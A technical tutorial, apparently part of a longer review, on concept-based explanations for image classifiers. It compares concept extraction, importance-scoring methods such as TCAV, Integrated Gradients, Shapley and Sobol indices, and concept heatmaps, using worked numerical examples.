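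The unexplained share of the activations can also differ greatly from the unexplained share of the prediction. A 7% error in the activations leaves 17% of the "shovel" score unexplained if the score includes the fourth unit, and none of it unexplained otherwise. A user who can edit activations can check this before scoring any concepts by comparing h(uWᵀ) with f(x) for the image.

### Stability in larger concept banks

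Sparse autoencoders make much larger banks practical, but their concepts can change between training runs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) extracted 2,000 concepts from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. A common type of sparse autoencoder explained 89.5% of the variance in the activations, against 67.4% for semi-NMF. They then repeated the extraction on the same data with different random seeds and paired each concept vector with its best match in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.54 for the autoencoder and 0.93 for semi-NMF, where 1 means identical vectors.

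Fel and colleagues interpret the average cosine similarity of 0.54 to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear and the other half are new. The same average could arise if every concept vector turned by about 57 degrees. In either case, retraining the autoencoder may change an explanation. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another run.

To fix this, they force each concept vector to be close to a weighted average of real activations. This version explained 89.3% of the variance and reached a stability of 0.93, so stability improved with almost no loss in reconstruction.

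Stable concepts can still be wrong. To test this, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects from a known set and checked whether they could identify the objects present from the extracted concepts. On ResNet activations, the constrained autoencoder scored 96%, the ordinary one about 82% and K-means 76%. Each set had between 9 and 20 objects, so if all objects appear equally often, answering "absent" every time would be right in 56% to 80% of cases, which makes the lower scores less impressive.

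### Which layer to use

In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues also ran their comparison on four successive blocks of the ResNet50. The last block generally scored best on the extraction measures, and importance scores were more faithful there too. A late layer is therefore a reasonable place to start, but its reconstruction error may be low because distinctions between concepts have disappeared. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues explain that a classifier has to make its classes separable by the final layer, so the activations of images in the same class gradually merge. Merged activations should be easier to rebuild from a few vectors.

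CRAFT's recursive step can recover some of these distinctions, because the parts of a mixed concept may still be separate at an earlier layer. Participants in Fel and colleagues' experiments found the resulting sub-concepts more coherent than the original concepts. ACE and ICE perform a simple version of this step, since they take images that the final layer groups into a class and split them at an earlier layer.

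The user must also decide how to handle the spatial grid in a convolutional layer. CRAFT averages each feature map over the whole grid before factorisation, so "grass" is the same concept wherever it appears. According to Fel and colleagues, ICE works on the maps before averaging and can treat grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as two concepts.

Sub-concepts need their own concept bank, and their coefficients needn't add up to the coefficient of the concept they came from. Sub-concepts are also further from the output, and Fel and colleagues warn that derivative-based importance scores become noisier with that distance. That noise is one reason CRAFT scores concepts with Sobol indices.

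## Scoring how much each concept matters

As before, the function to explain takes the concept coefficients and returns the network's output:

F(u) = h(uWᵀ)

F returns one number, usually the class score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues point out that earlier concept methods scored concepts only with the gradient and the total Sobol index, and they derive seven more ways to score them. Different scoring methods can rank different concepts as most important, even when the network is simple and the reconstruction is perfect.

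### Scores that need gradients

TCAV starts from a directional derivative. Kim and colleagues add a tiny multiple ε of the concept vector wᵢ to the activations and measure how fast the class score changes:

Sᵢ(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εwᵢ) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · wᵢ

By the chain rule, this is the plain gradient ∂F/∂uᵢ. The only difference is that Kim and colleagues compute it at the real activations a, while Fel and colleagues compute it at the reconstruction uWᵀ.

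The size of the plain gradient depends on the length of the concept vector wᵢ. Making wᵢ four times longer and dividing uᵢ by four leaves the reconstruction unchanged but multiplies the gradient by four. Kim and colleagues avoid this by giving every vector length 1. NMF doesn't fix the lengths, so anyone who ranks its concepts by plain gradient has to rescale the vectors first.

Gradient times input doesn't have this problem, because the two changes cancel:

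uᵢ × ∂F/∂uᵢ

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from baseline coefficients u′ to the actual ones:

(uᵢ − u′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(u′ + α(u − u′))/∂uᵢ dα

Fel and colleagues set the baseline to zero and approximate the integral with 30 steps. The main text of their paper gives the path as u′α + (1 − α)(u − u′), which looks like a misprint, since the appendix has the standard formula. With a zero baseline, this path is the standard one run backwards, and the result is the same. With any other baseline, one end of the path is u − u′ instead of u, so the scores are wrong.

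A zero baseline is natural for NMF, where a coefficient of zero means the concept is absent. PCA usually subtracts the average activations first, so a coefficient of zero means an average amount of the concept.

### Scores that need only activation editing

Occlusion removes one concept at a time and takes the fall in the output:

F(u) − F(u with uᵢ = 0)

RISE removes random sets of concepts and averages the output over the cases in which concept i remains. With a random mask m, whose entries are 1 for concepts that stay and 0 for those that go, its score is

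E[ F(u ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1 ]

The Shapley value is the average amount that concept i adds to the output when a user starts from zero and restores the concepts one by one in random order. For k concepts, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ F(u_{S∪{i}}) − F(u_S) ]

Here S runs over every set of concepts that excludes concept i, and u_S keeps the coefficients of the concepts in S and sets the rest to zero. The fraction with factorials is the probability that exactly the concepts in S come before concept i in a random ordering.

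The total Sobol index uses masks with values anywhere between 0 and 1, so it weakens concepts by random amounts as well as removing them:

Sᵢ = E[ Var( F(u ⊙ m) when only mᵢ varies ) ] / Var( F(u ⊙ m) )

Of these scores, only the plain gradient can show that a concept matters by its absence. Suppose a network recognises horses partly because they have no stripes. In a photograph of a horse, the coefficient for "stripes" is zero, and multiplying zero by a mask changes nothing. Occlusion, Shapley and Sobol therefore give "stripes" a score of zero, as do gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. RISE gives it the average output over all masks, which is that method's neutral value. The plain gradient can still show that adding stripes would lower the network's output for "horse".

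### A linear example

Suppose the score for "zebra" depends on three concepts:

F(u) = u₁ + 3u₂ − 2u₃

The three concepts are, in order, "grass", "stripes" and "saddle", and a saddle counts against a zebra. A photograph has coefficients (4, 1, 0.5), meaning a lot of grass, some stripes and a trace of a saddle. The contributions are 4, 3 and −1, and the output is 6.

| Method | Grass | Stripes | Saddle |
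|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (TCAV derivative) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, Shapley | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| RISE, keeping each concept half the time | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

The plain gradient ranks "stripes" first because one more unit of stripes would raise the score by 3. Gradient times input and occlusion rank "grass" first because the grass in this photograph contributes 4 of the 6 points. Both rankings are correct, but a user who wants to know why the network recognised this zebra needs the contributions. The gradient is more useful for predicting how a small change would affect the output.

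RISE gives "saddle" a positive score even though the concept lowers the output, because the average also includes the other concepts' contributions. Subtracting the average output over all masks, which is 3, leaves 2, 1.5 and −0.5, each half of the concept's true contribution.

As in the "shovel" example, each Sobol index is a concept's squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. The indices here are 16/26, 9/26 and 1/26, so "saddle" has a positive index even though its contribution is negative. In the Sobol paper, Fel and colleagues propose a signed variant that multiplies each index by the sign of the occlusion score, which would give −0.04 for "saddle".

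They tested the signed variant on pixels and words, but not on concepts, and the results were mixed. It was better overall than the unsigned index at pointing to the right object in photographs with several kinds of object, where hiding a different object can cause much of the variance. The unsigned index was more faithful on ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one object, but the signed variant was more faithful when they deleted words from film reviews.

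### A redundant example

Networks often have more than one way to recognise something. Suppose that either of two concepts is enough for "car", "wheel" with coefficient 3 or "headlight" with coefficient 2, and that the output is the larger of the two:

F(u) = max(u₁, u₂)

| Method | Wheel | Headlight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (TCAV derivative) | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | 3 | 0 |
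| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 2 | 1 |
| RISE, keeping each concept half the time | 3 | 2.5 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.92 | 0.19 |

Gradient times input assigns all the credit to "wheel" because a small change to "headlight" has no effect. Integrated Gradients does the same because its path shrinks both coefficients in proportion, so "wheel" remains larger all the way to the baseline.

Occlusion gives "wheel" a score of only 1, because "headlight" keeps the output at 2 when "wheel" is removed. The two occlusion scores add up to 1, although the output is 3. If both coefficients were 3, occlusion would give both concepts a score of zero, and a user might conclude that neither concept matters.

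The Shapley value averages each concept's contribution over both orders. If "wheel" comes first, it adds 3 and "headlight" then adds nothing. If "headlight" comes first, it adds 2 and "wheel" adds the remaining 1. The averages are 2 for "wheel" and 1 for "headlight", which sum to the output.

The Sobol indices also assign "headlight" some importance, because random masks sometimes weaken "wheel" enough for "headlight" to dominate. The indices sum to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the concepts. First-order Sobol indices, which exclude interactions, are 0.81 and 0.08 here. The remaining tenth of the variance comes from the interaction, a sign that each concept's effect depends on the other.

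Whether "headlight" should get any credit depends on what the user wants to know. The headlight makes no difference for this photograph as it stands, but it would matter to someone who wanted to predict what the network does when another car hides the wheels.

### ConceptSHAP measures accuracy

The best-known use of Shapley values for concepts applies them to a different quantity. ConceptSHAP, a method that Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, replaces F in the Shapley formula with a completeness score for a whole dataset. The score is the share of the network's accuracy above chance that survives when only a given set of concepts is available:

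η(S) = (accuracy using only the concepts in S − chance) / (accuracy of the full network − chance)

It has nothing to do with the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

To compute η(S), Yeh and colleagues first measure how well the activations match each concept vector. They then train a small network to rebuild the activations from these measurements. Finally, they pass the rebuilt activations to h and count how often the prediction is right. Training the network requires gradients through h, and measuring accuracy requires labelled data. A user who can only edit activations can't carry out this procedure.

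Yeh and colleagues use an exclusive-or to show what first-order scores miss. The output is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. Knowing about only one of them is no better than guessing, so each alone has a completeness of 0, but together they have a completeness of 1. ConceptSHAP gives each one half. TCAV can miss both. If we write the function as u₁ + u₂ − 2u₁u₂, the derivative for the first concept is +1 when the second is absent and −1 when it is present. Half the images with output 1 therefore have a positive derivative, and the TCAV score is 0.5, the value expected from a meaningless direction.

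An experiment with film reviews also showed the difference between accuracy and effect. Yeh and colleagues extracted four concepts from a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative, and added phrases typical of each concept to the end of test reviews. The network's average score, where higher is more positive, was originally 0.516. Phrases for the first concept, which included "wasting my time", lowered it to 0.103, while those for the second, a milder negative concept, lowered it to 0.364. Yet the second concept had a higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 compared with 0.280 for the first. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept may help the network detect weakly negative reviews, which would improve accuracy even if its effect on a typical review is smaller.

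Shapley values should add up to the total, which here is the completeness of the four concepts together. Yeh and colleagues report a completeness of 0.97, but their four ConceptSHAP scores add up to only 0.90.

The concepts in such an explanation belong to a dataset or a class. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) argues that class-level methods neglect the structure of each image, and it applies Shapley values to concepts in single images instead. It also notes that approximating the Shapley value may slightly break the properties that make it attractive.

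### From one image to a class

A user who wants a score for a whole class has to combine the scores of many images. TCAV does this by counting signs:

TCAV score of concept i = (number of images in the class with Sᵢ(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

If a concept raises the class score slightly in 90 images and lowers it greatly in 10, its TCAV score is 0.9. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the TCAV score ignores magnitudes and that a user could choose another measure.

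Related concepts are also hard to score separately, because their vectors point in similar directions. "Brown hair" and "black hair" may both get a high TCAV score when the network responds only to what they share. Kim and colleagues therefore train a classifier to separate the two sets of example images from each other instead of from random images. The derivative along the resulting vector shows which hair colour raises the class score more. For "striped", they use pictures of dotted and meshed textures as the contrasting set.

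In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues score each concept's importance separately for each image and derive two class-level measures from these scores. Prevalence is the share of images in which a concept is the most important one, and reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A pile of round yellow objects was much less reliable, with an accuracy of only 40%.

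Scores for single images also help explain mistakes, which a class average can't do. Fel and colleagues found that the network had labelled an orange as a lemon because of the peel texture, and part of a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

### Testing the scores

We know how much each concept matters in the examples above, but not in real networks. Fel and colleagues therefore adapt three tests from research on pixel heatmaps. All three remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero.

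- C-Deletion removes the concepts one after another, starting with the most important, and records the output each time. A smaller area under the curve is better.
- C-Insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the most important concepts first. A larger area is better.
- C-μFidelity removes random sets of concepts, all of the same size, and measures the correlation between the fall in the output and the sum of the importance scores in the set. The best possible value is 1.

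The main text of *A Holistic Approach* says C-Insertion adds concepts in "increasing order of importance", but the proof in the appendix adds the most important ones first, which is the order that makes sense for this test.

In the zebra example, gradient times input ranks the concepts as "grass", "stripes" and "saddle". Deleting them in that order takes the output from 6 to 2, then −1, then 0, and the area under the curve is 4. The plain gradient puts "stripes" before "grass", so the output goes from 6 to 3, then −1, then 0, and the area is 5. For insertion, where a larger area is better, the area is 14 for gradient times input and 13 for the plain gradient. With sets of one concept, C-μFidelity is 1 for gradient times input, 0.96 for Sobol and 0.83 for the plain gradient.

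Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the concepts, so they can't show whether a method has divided the credit sensibly. In the redundant example, every method in the table ranks "wheel" above "headlight", so all of them get identical results, even though some give "headlight" no credit and Shapley gives it a third.

### The penultimate-layer theorem

Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible result on all three tests when the concepts come from the penultimate layer. The reason is that only a linear map remains between this layer and the class score. If v contains the class's weights and b is a constant, then

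F(u) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ, where cᵢ = uᵢ × (wᵢ · v)

Each concept makes a contribution cᵢ that doesn't depend on the other concepts. Removing a set of concepts lowers the output by the sum of their contributions, so removing those with the largest contributions lowers it the most for any given number removed. Inserting concepts in the same order, largest first, is also best. Fel and colleagues prove this with matroids, mathematical structures in which taking the best item at every step always leads to the best set.

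Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all return exactly cᵢ. The appendix has an extra factor of one half in the result for Integrated Gradients, which must be a mistake because the scores would then add up to only half the change in the output. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem. RISE returns half of cᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every concept, so it ranks the concepts in the same order. The constant doesn't affect C-μFidelity either, because all the sets have the same size, so it adds the same amount to every sum.

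Shapley values also equal cᵢ in this case, so they are optimal too, although the theorem doesn't list them. Sobol indices can fail because they lose the sign. If the saddle in the zebra photograph had a coefficient of 2.5, its contribution would be −5, and the Sobol index would rank it first. Removing it would raise the output from 2 to 7, whereas a deletion test rewards a drop. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad can also fail because they ignore how much of each concept the image contains. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under added noise, gives zero for every concept because the gradient of a linear map never changes.

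The argument doesn't hold at earlier layers, as Fel and colleagues stress. Suppose the output is max(u₁, u₂ + u₃) and the coefficients are (3, 2, 2). The best single concept to restore is the first, which gives an output of 3. The best pair is the second and third, which gives 4. No ranking can be best at both steps, because the best pair doesn't include the best single concept.

The theorem also depends on how the tests remove a concept. Suppose an average photograph has a "grass" coefficient of 4, a "stripes" coefficient of 0 and a "saddle" coefficient of 0.5. Replacing each coefficient in the zebra photograph with its average, instead of with zero, would leave the output unchanged for "grass" and lower it by 3 for "stripes", so "stripes" would become the most important concept. The four methods are optimal because they use the same zero baseline as the tests, which doesn't establish that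 zero is the right baseline.

Finally, the tests start from h(uWᵀ), so they don't measure the reconstruction error. A score can be perfect on all three even if the network relies on something missing from the concept bank. The theorem also covers only the class score before softmax. A probability depends on all the other classes' scores too, and it isn't a linear function of the coefficients.

Within these limits, a user at the penultimate layer can simply multiply each coefficient by its weight, since methods that need more computation would give the same ranking or a worse one. Fel and colleagues use Integrated Gradients with NMF at this layer in their later analyses.

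### Sobol indices against TCAV scores

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues chose Sobol indices over TCAV scores because derivatives taken far from the output are noisy. A Sobol index compares outputs after large changes to the coefficients, so small irregularities in the function should affect it less.

To test this, they ranked the same concepts by Sobol index and by TCAV score, then removed or restored them in order of importance. They used a ResNet50V2 and 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, and repeated the measurement with five random seeds. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves for both deletion and insertion. It also did better when they replaced NMF with each of three other extraction methods, including PCA and ICA.

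With so many images, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show that noisy gradients caused it. A TCAV score also doesn't account for the size of the derivative or the amount of the concept in the image, and either omission could make the ranking wrong. The zebra example has no noise, yet TCAV can't rank "grass" against "stripes". The derivatives for both are positive in every image, so both get a TCAV score of 1, while "saddle" gets 0. The same happens for any fixed concept bank at the penultimate layer, where every TCAV score is 0 or 1.

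A comparison with gradient times input or Integrated Gradients would test the noise argument better, because these methods use gradients but keep their magnitudes. The CRAFT result is a good reason to avoid ranking concepts by TCAV score, but a much weaker reason to avoid gradients altogether.

### What the scores cost

A user runs g once per image to get the coefficients, and every further evaluation involves only h. The table gives the number of evaluations for one image and 25 concepts, which is how many concepts Fel and colleagues used in the CRAFT experiments.

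| Method | Access needed | Evaluations of h |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV derivative, gradient times input | gradients | 1, with its gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients and activation editing | about 30, with gradients |
| Occlusion | activation editing | 26 |
| RISE | activation editing | one per random mask |
| Total Sobol index | activation editing | 864 with 32 samples |
| Exact Shapley value | activation editing | 33,554,432 |

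The Sobol figure comes from the Jansen estimator. The user draws two sets of N random masks and computes the outputs for both. For each concept, the user then replaces only that concept's mask values in the first set with those from the second and computes the outputs again. Half the average squared difference between the original and altered outputs estimates the variance due to that concept. The procedure needs N(k + 2) evaluations, or 32 × 27 = 864 here. Only first-order indices require the outputs for the second set, so computing just the total indices takes 832 evaluations.

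The number of samples affects quality. When Fel and colleagues reduced the evaluations from 3,936 to 492 for pixel heatmaps with 121 regions, the deletion score worsened from 0.121 to 0.151. Removing pixels at random scored 0.235, so using 492 evaluations kept most of the improvement over random removal.

RISE converges more slowly than Sobol. In another pixel experiment, Fel and colleagues compared each method's ranking after 1,000 evaluations with its ranking after 10,000. The rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE. This is probably because the output under a RISE mask depends on every concept the mask removes, while the Jansen estimator compares outputs from pairs of masks that differ in only one concept.

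ConceptSHAP takes even more computation than exact Shapley values for F, because each set of concepts needs its own completeness score. Four concepts form only 16 sets, but the 53 concepts that Yeh and colleagues found in a network that classifies animals form about nine quadrillion, so their ConceptSHAP values must be approximated.

The number of evaluations matters less when h is small. After the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, 864 evaluations are a single matrix multiplication, which takes far less time than one run of the whole network. At an early layer, h contains most of the network, so 864 evaluations for each of 1,000 images would take nearly as long as 864,000 full runs. Gradient times input would need only 1,000 evaluations with gradients. This saving also explains why gradient approximations are appealing in large language models.

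## Finding where a concept appears in the input

A concept's importance score doesn't show which part of the image contains the concept. To find out, the function to explain is

x ↦ uᵢ(g(x))

The first stage, g, is an ordinary part of the network. The second stage turns the activations into coefficients, and how hard it is to differentiate depends on how the concepts were obtained. If a concept is a vector from a linear classifier, the second stage is a dot product, whose derivative is the vector itself. If the concepts come from an NMF bank, the coefficients are the solution to an optimisation problem, and a white-box method requires the derivative of that solution.

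### Non-negative least squares

For a new image with activations a and a fixed concept bank W, CRAFT chooses the coefficients that minimise

½‖a − uWᵀ‖², with every uᵢ ≥ 0

This problem is called non-negative least squares (NNLS). It has exactly one solution if no concept vector is a linear combination of the others.

Suppose a layer has three units and the bank contains two concept vectors, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). An image with activations (2, 3, 1) has coefficients u = (2, 1), because twice the first vector plus the second equals the activations.

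A simpler approach would be to drop the constraint and use the pseudo-inverse, a matrix that gives the ordinary least-squares answer in one multiplication:

u = aW(WᵀW)⁻¹

For this bank, the formula becomes

u₁ = (2a₁ + a₂ − a₃)/3
u₂ = (−a₁ + a₂ + 2a₃)/3

The pseudo-inverse gives the right answer for (2, 3, 1), but for an image with activations (2, 1, 0) it gives u = (5/3, −1/3). A negative amount of a concept has no meaning in a bank whose concepts can only be added. The CRAFT paper (Fel et al.) rejects the pseudo-inverse because it solves the least-squares problem without NMF's non-negativity constraint.

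Replacing the negative coefficient with zero afterwards doesn't give the NNLS solution. The pseudo-inverse gives concept 1 a coefficient of 5/3, which is too large unless some of concept 2 is subtracted. Without concept 2, the best coefficient for concept 1 is 1.5, so the NNLS solution is u = (1.5, 0). Its squared error is 0.50, compared with 0.56 for (5/3, 0).

In practice, an iterative solver finds the solution, because the 25 concepts that Fel and colleagues use can be present or absent in about 33 million combinations. With only two concepts, a user could find the solution by trying all four combinations.

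### Differentiating the solution

An iterative solver has no formula to differentiate. One option is to backpropagate through all its iterations, but CRAFT uses implicit differentiation, which needs only the final solution and the equations it satisfies.

For each concept, let sᵢ be the rate at which the objective would rise if uᵢ increased slightly:

s = (uWᵀ − a)W

At the solution, three conditions hold for every concept:

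uᵢ ≥ 0, sᵢ ≥ 0, uᵢsᵢ = 0

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for this problem. If a concept is present, its coefficient is at the best value, so sᵢ is zero. If it is absent, adding it would not reduce the error, so sᵢ is zero or positive. In the example with activations (2, 1, 0), s₂ is 0.5, so adding a little of concept 2 would increase the reconstruction error.

Now let the activations change by a tiny amount da. The coefficients change by du and the rates by ds, and the equations must still hold:

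du WᵀW − ds = da W
uᵢ dsᵢ + sᵢ duᵢ = 0

For a concept that is present, uᵢ is positive and sᵢ is zero, so the second equation gives dsᵢ = 0. For an absent concept with a positive sᵢ, it gives duᵢ = 0. The absent concepts therefore drop out of the first equation. If P stands for the concepts that are present, and W_P for the bank with only their vectors, then

du_P = da W_P(W_PᵀW_P)⁻¹

The correct derivative is thus a pseudo-inverse after all, but of a smaller bank that contains only the concepts in this image.

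| Activations | Coefficients | Derivative of u₁ | Derivative of u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1, −1)/3 | (−1, 1, 2)/3 |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0)/2 | (0, 0, 0) |

In the second row, concept 2 is absent and small changes to the activations don't make it appear, so its gradient is zero. The pseudo-inverse of the full bank would instead give a coefficient of −1/3 and a gradient of (−1, 1, 2)/3. A user would then get a detailed heatmap for a concept that the image doesn't contain.

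The derivative doesn't exist where a concept is about to appear or disappear. For example, at activations of (2, 2, 0), both u₂ and s₂ are zero. Raising the third unit increases u₂ at a rate of 2/3, while lowering it leaves u₂ at zero. Real activations will rarely be exactly at such a point, but near one, a small change in the image can switch the gradient between zero and nonzero.

Fel and colleagues write the derivative in a more general form. They stack the optimality equations into one function F, and the implicit function theorem gives

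∂(solution)/∂(activations) = −(∂₁F)⁻¹ ∂₂F

where ∂₁ and ∂₂ are the derivatives with respect to the solution and the activations. Their version also covers the derivative of the bank itself, which a new image doesn't need because its bank is fixed.

Scikit-learn's NMF solver doesn't return the rates s, so Fel and colleagues wrote a second solver for CRAFT that does. They started it from scikit-learn's solution to save time, and solved the resulting linear system iteratively instead of inverting a large matrix. With a fixed bank, the shorter formula should be enough, and it requires only the list of positive coefficients and the inverse of a matrix no larger than 25 by 25.

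### From activations to pixels

The chain rule extends the gradient to the pixels:

∇ₓuᵢ = Σⱼ (∂uᵢ/∂aⱼ) ∇ₓaⱼ

The software treats the derivatives ∂uᵢ/∂aⱼ as fixed weights, forms the weighted sum of the activations and backpropagates that sum through g. Each concept has its own weights, so each needs its own backward pass. Fel and colleagues do this step partly by hand because their solver runs in JAX and their network in TensorFlow, and the two frameworks are incompatible. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and other gradient methods can then use the resulting gradient as usual.

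The negative entries in the derivatives can make these maps confusing. The third unit has a weight of −1/3 in the derivative of u₁, although the vector for concept 1 doesn't involve that unit. This happens because both concepts use the second unit. More activity in the third unit points to more of concept 2, which then accounts for more of the second unit's activity and leaves less for concept 1. Pixels that show one concept can therefore get negative scores on another concept's map, even if the network doesn't treat the two as opposites.

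Grad-CAM, which Fel and colleagues use for their concept attribution maps, is especially simple when the concepts come from the last convolutional layer after average pooling. Suppose the layer has only two positions, the left and right halves of the image, with activations of (4, 4, 0) on the left and (0, 2, 2) on the right. Their average is (2, 3, 1), as in the first example. Grad-CAM weights each position's activations by the derivatives in the table and divides by the number of positions. A cruder map would use the dot product of each position's activations with the concept vector.

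| | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, concept 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, concept 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dot product, concept 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Dot product, concept 2 | 4 | 4 |

Grad-CAM locates concept 1 entirely in the left half and concept 2 entirely in the right half. The scores in each row add up to the concept's coefficient. The dot product doesn't show which half contains concept 2, because both concepts activate the second unit.

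White-box maps usually require gradient access, but a user can compute this version of Grad-CAM from the layer's pre-pooling activations because it never differentiates g. Elisha and colleagues also read their concept maps directly from a layer's feature maps.

### Locating a concept without gradients

Occlusion gives the same locations in this example. Suppose a grey patch over the right half reduces that half's activations to zero. The average falls from (2, 3, 1) to (2, 2, 0), and solving the NNLS problem again gives u = (2, 0). Concept 2's coefficient has fallen to zero and concept 1's hasn't changed, so concept 2 is on the right. Covering the left half instead gives average activations of (0, 1, 1) and coefficients of (0, 1), so concept 1 is on the left.

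Unlike the gradient, occlusion works at (2, 2, 0), because it only compares solutions and doesn't need a derivative there.

Hiding patches can also give a score to a concept that is absent from the image. Take the image with activations (2, 1, 0) and coefficients (1.5, 0), and suppose hiding a patch reduces the first activation to zero. The activations become (0, 1, 0), and the new coefficients are (1/3, 1/3). Concept 2's coefficient has risen from 0 to 1/3, so the patch gets a negative score on the map for concept 2. The gradient map for concept 2 would be blank.

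The new coefficients describe the altered image poorly. The relative reconstruction error rises from 0.32 to 0.58 after the patch, because neither concept vector fits an activation in which only the second unit is active. A user can run the same check on real masked images with almost no extra computation. If the error rises sharply, the mask has produced activations that the concept bank doesn't cover, and the change in the coefficients is hard to interpret.

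### Noise, resolution and baselines

Gradients in large vision models are noisy, and concept maps are noisy too because their gradients pass through g. NNLS adds more noise because its derivatives change abruptly whenever a concept enters or leaves the solution. SmoothGrad averages over some of these jumps, but the result mixes the gradients of several solutions. Perturbation methods measure the effect of large changes to the input, so their maps are usually smoother.

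Smoother maps show less detail. Occlusion can't locate anything much smaller than its patch, and smaller patches require more runs of the model. Grad-CAM is limited to the coarse grid of the layer it uses. Pixel gradients have the full resolution of the image, though the detail may be noise.

Stretching such a grid over the image also assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it. *FAME* (2026), which proposes a gradient method for image classification and face recognition, reports that cells in deep networks respond to a much larger area. In the example with two halves, the left half's activations might depend partly on pixels in the right half, but Grad-CAM would still assign those activations to the left. Occluding the right half would show the dependence, because the left half's activations would also change.

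Occlusion requires choosing what to put in place of the hidden pixels. Black patches can introduce misleading shapes. Blurring avoids hard edges, but *FAME* points out that modern networks perform well on heavily blurred images, so a blurred region can still contain the information the user meant to remove.

Integrated Gradients has a similar problem when its baseline image is black. Black pixels then match the baseline and get zero attribution, even on a map for "black fur". Occlusion with black patches would fail in much the same way, since covering black fur with black barely changes the image.

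Concept maps have one advantage over ordinary heatmaps, because the user can check whether the baseline contains the concept. The scores from Integrated Gradients add up to uᵢ(g(x)) − uᵢ(g(x′)), so the baseline x′ should contain none of the concept. To check this, the user runs x′ through g once and solves for its coefficients. If a black picture has a coefficient of 0.4 for "black fur", a grey or blurred baseline may be better.

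### What the maps cost

Gradient methods usually need much less computation than perturbation methods to produce a single heatmap. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which traces a prediction back to pixels in the training images, uses gradients partly for this reason. The advantage shrinks with several concepts, because gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each one, while perturbation methods can reuse the same set of masked images for all of them.

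The table gives the number of runs for one image of 224 by 224 pixels and 25 concepts. The figures for Integrated Gradients are based on 20 to 300 steps, the range Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

| Method | Forward runs of g | Backward runs through g |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM at the concept layer | 1 | 0 |
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | 1 | 25 |
| SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies | 15 | 375 |
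| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 | 500 to 7,500 |
| Occlusion, 30-pixel patches moved 10 pixels at a time | 401 | 0 |
| RISE with 8,000 masks | 8,000 | 0 |

A backward run that computes gradients only for the pixels takes roughly as much computation as a forward run. With 300 steps, Integrated Gradients needs about 7,800 runs for 25 concepts and 600 for one, while RISE needs 8,000 in both cases. Occlusion takes about as much computation as SmoothGrad for 25 concepts but far more for one.

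Solving the NNLS problems for the masked images adds little computation to black-box methods, and storing the activations takes little space. For the final layer of a ResNet50, 8,000 masked images produce about 16 million activations, or 66 megabytes at four bytes each. According to Fel, Sobol-based attribution needs less computation because it uses quasi-Monte Carlo sequences, which spread the masks more evenly than random draws.

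A user who wants maps for the two or three most important concepts in an image can start with gradients. Masking is more attractive for a large concept bank, or when the user expects to test other banks at the same layer.

### Concepts that are regions instead of directions

A concept can also be located without a concept vector. Crabbé and van der Schaar (*Concept Activation Regions*, NeurIPS 2022) point out that a concept's examples may form several separate clusters. Zebras and tigers both have stripes, but separating their activations helps a network classify animals. If the activations for lions and cows lie between those for zebras and tigers, no linear classifier can separate striped animals from plain ones.

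Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region of activation space. They collect N examples with the concept and N without it, and use a kernel κ, a function that is large when two sets of activations are close together. The concept density at activations a is

ρ(a) = (1/N) Σ κ(a, example with the concept) − (1/N) Σ κ(a, example without it)

The density is positive where examples with the concept are more common and negative where examples without it are more common. A support vector classifier trained on the same examples determines the boundary of the region.

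The heatmap comes from applying an attribution method to the density, x ↦ ρ(g(x)), rather than to the classifier. The classifier outputs only 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient. The density is smooth if the kernel is, so Integrated Gradients works on it, and the scores add up to the change in density between the baseline and the image. Black-box methods also work on the density, and they could even use the classifier's 0 or 1 outputs, as RISE can with a model that returns only labels.

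If a mask pushes the activations far from every example, the density falls towards zero, just as it would if the mask had hidden the concept. The map therefore can't distinguish a missing concept from unusual activations. For example, suppose the activations are a single number, with one positive example at 1, one negative example at −1 and the kernel exp(−distance²). The density is 0.98 at 1 but practically zero at 5, although a linear classifier would be more confident at 5.

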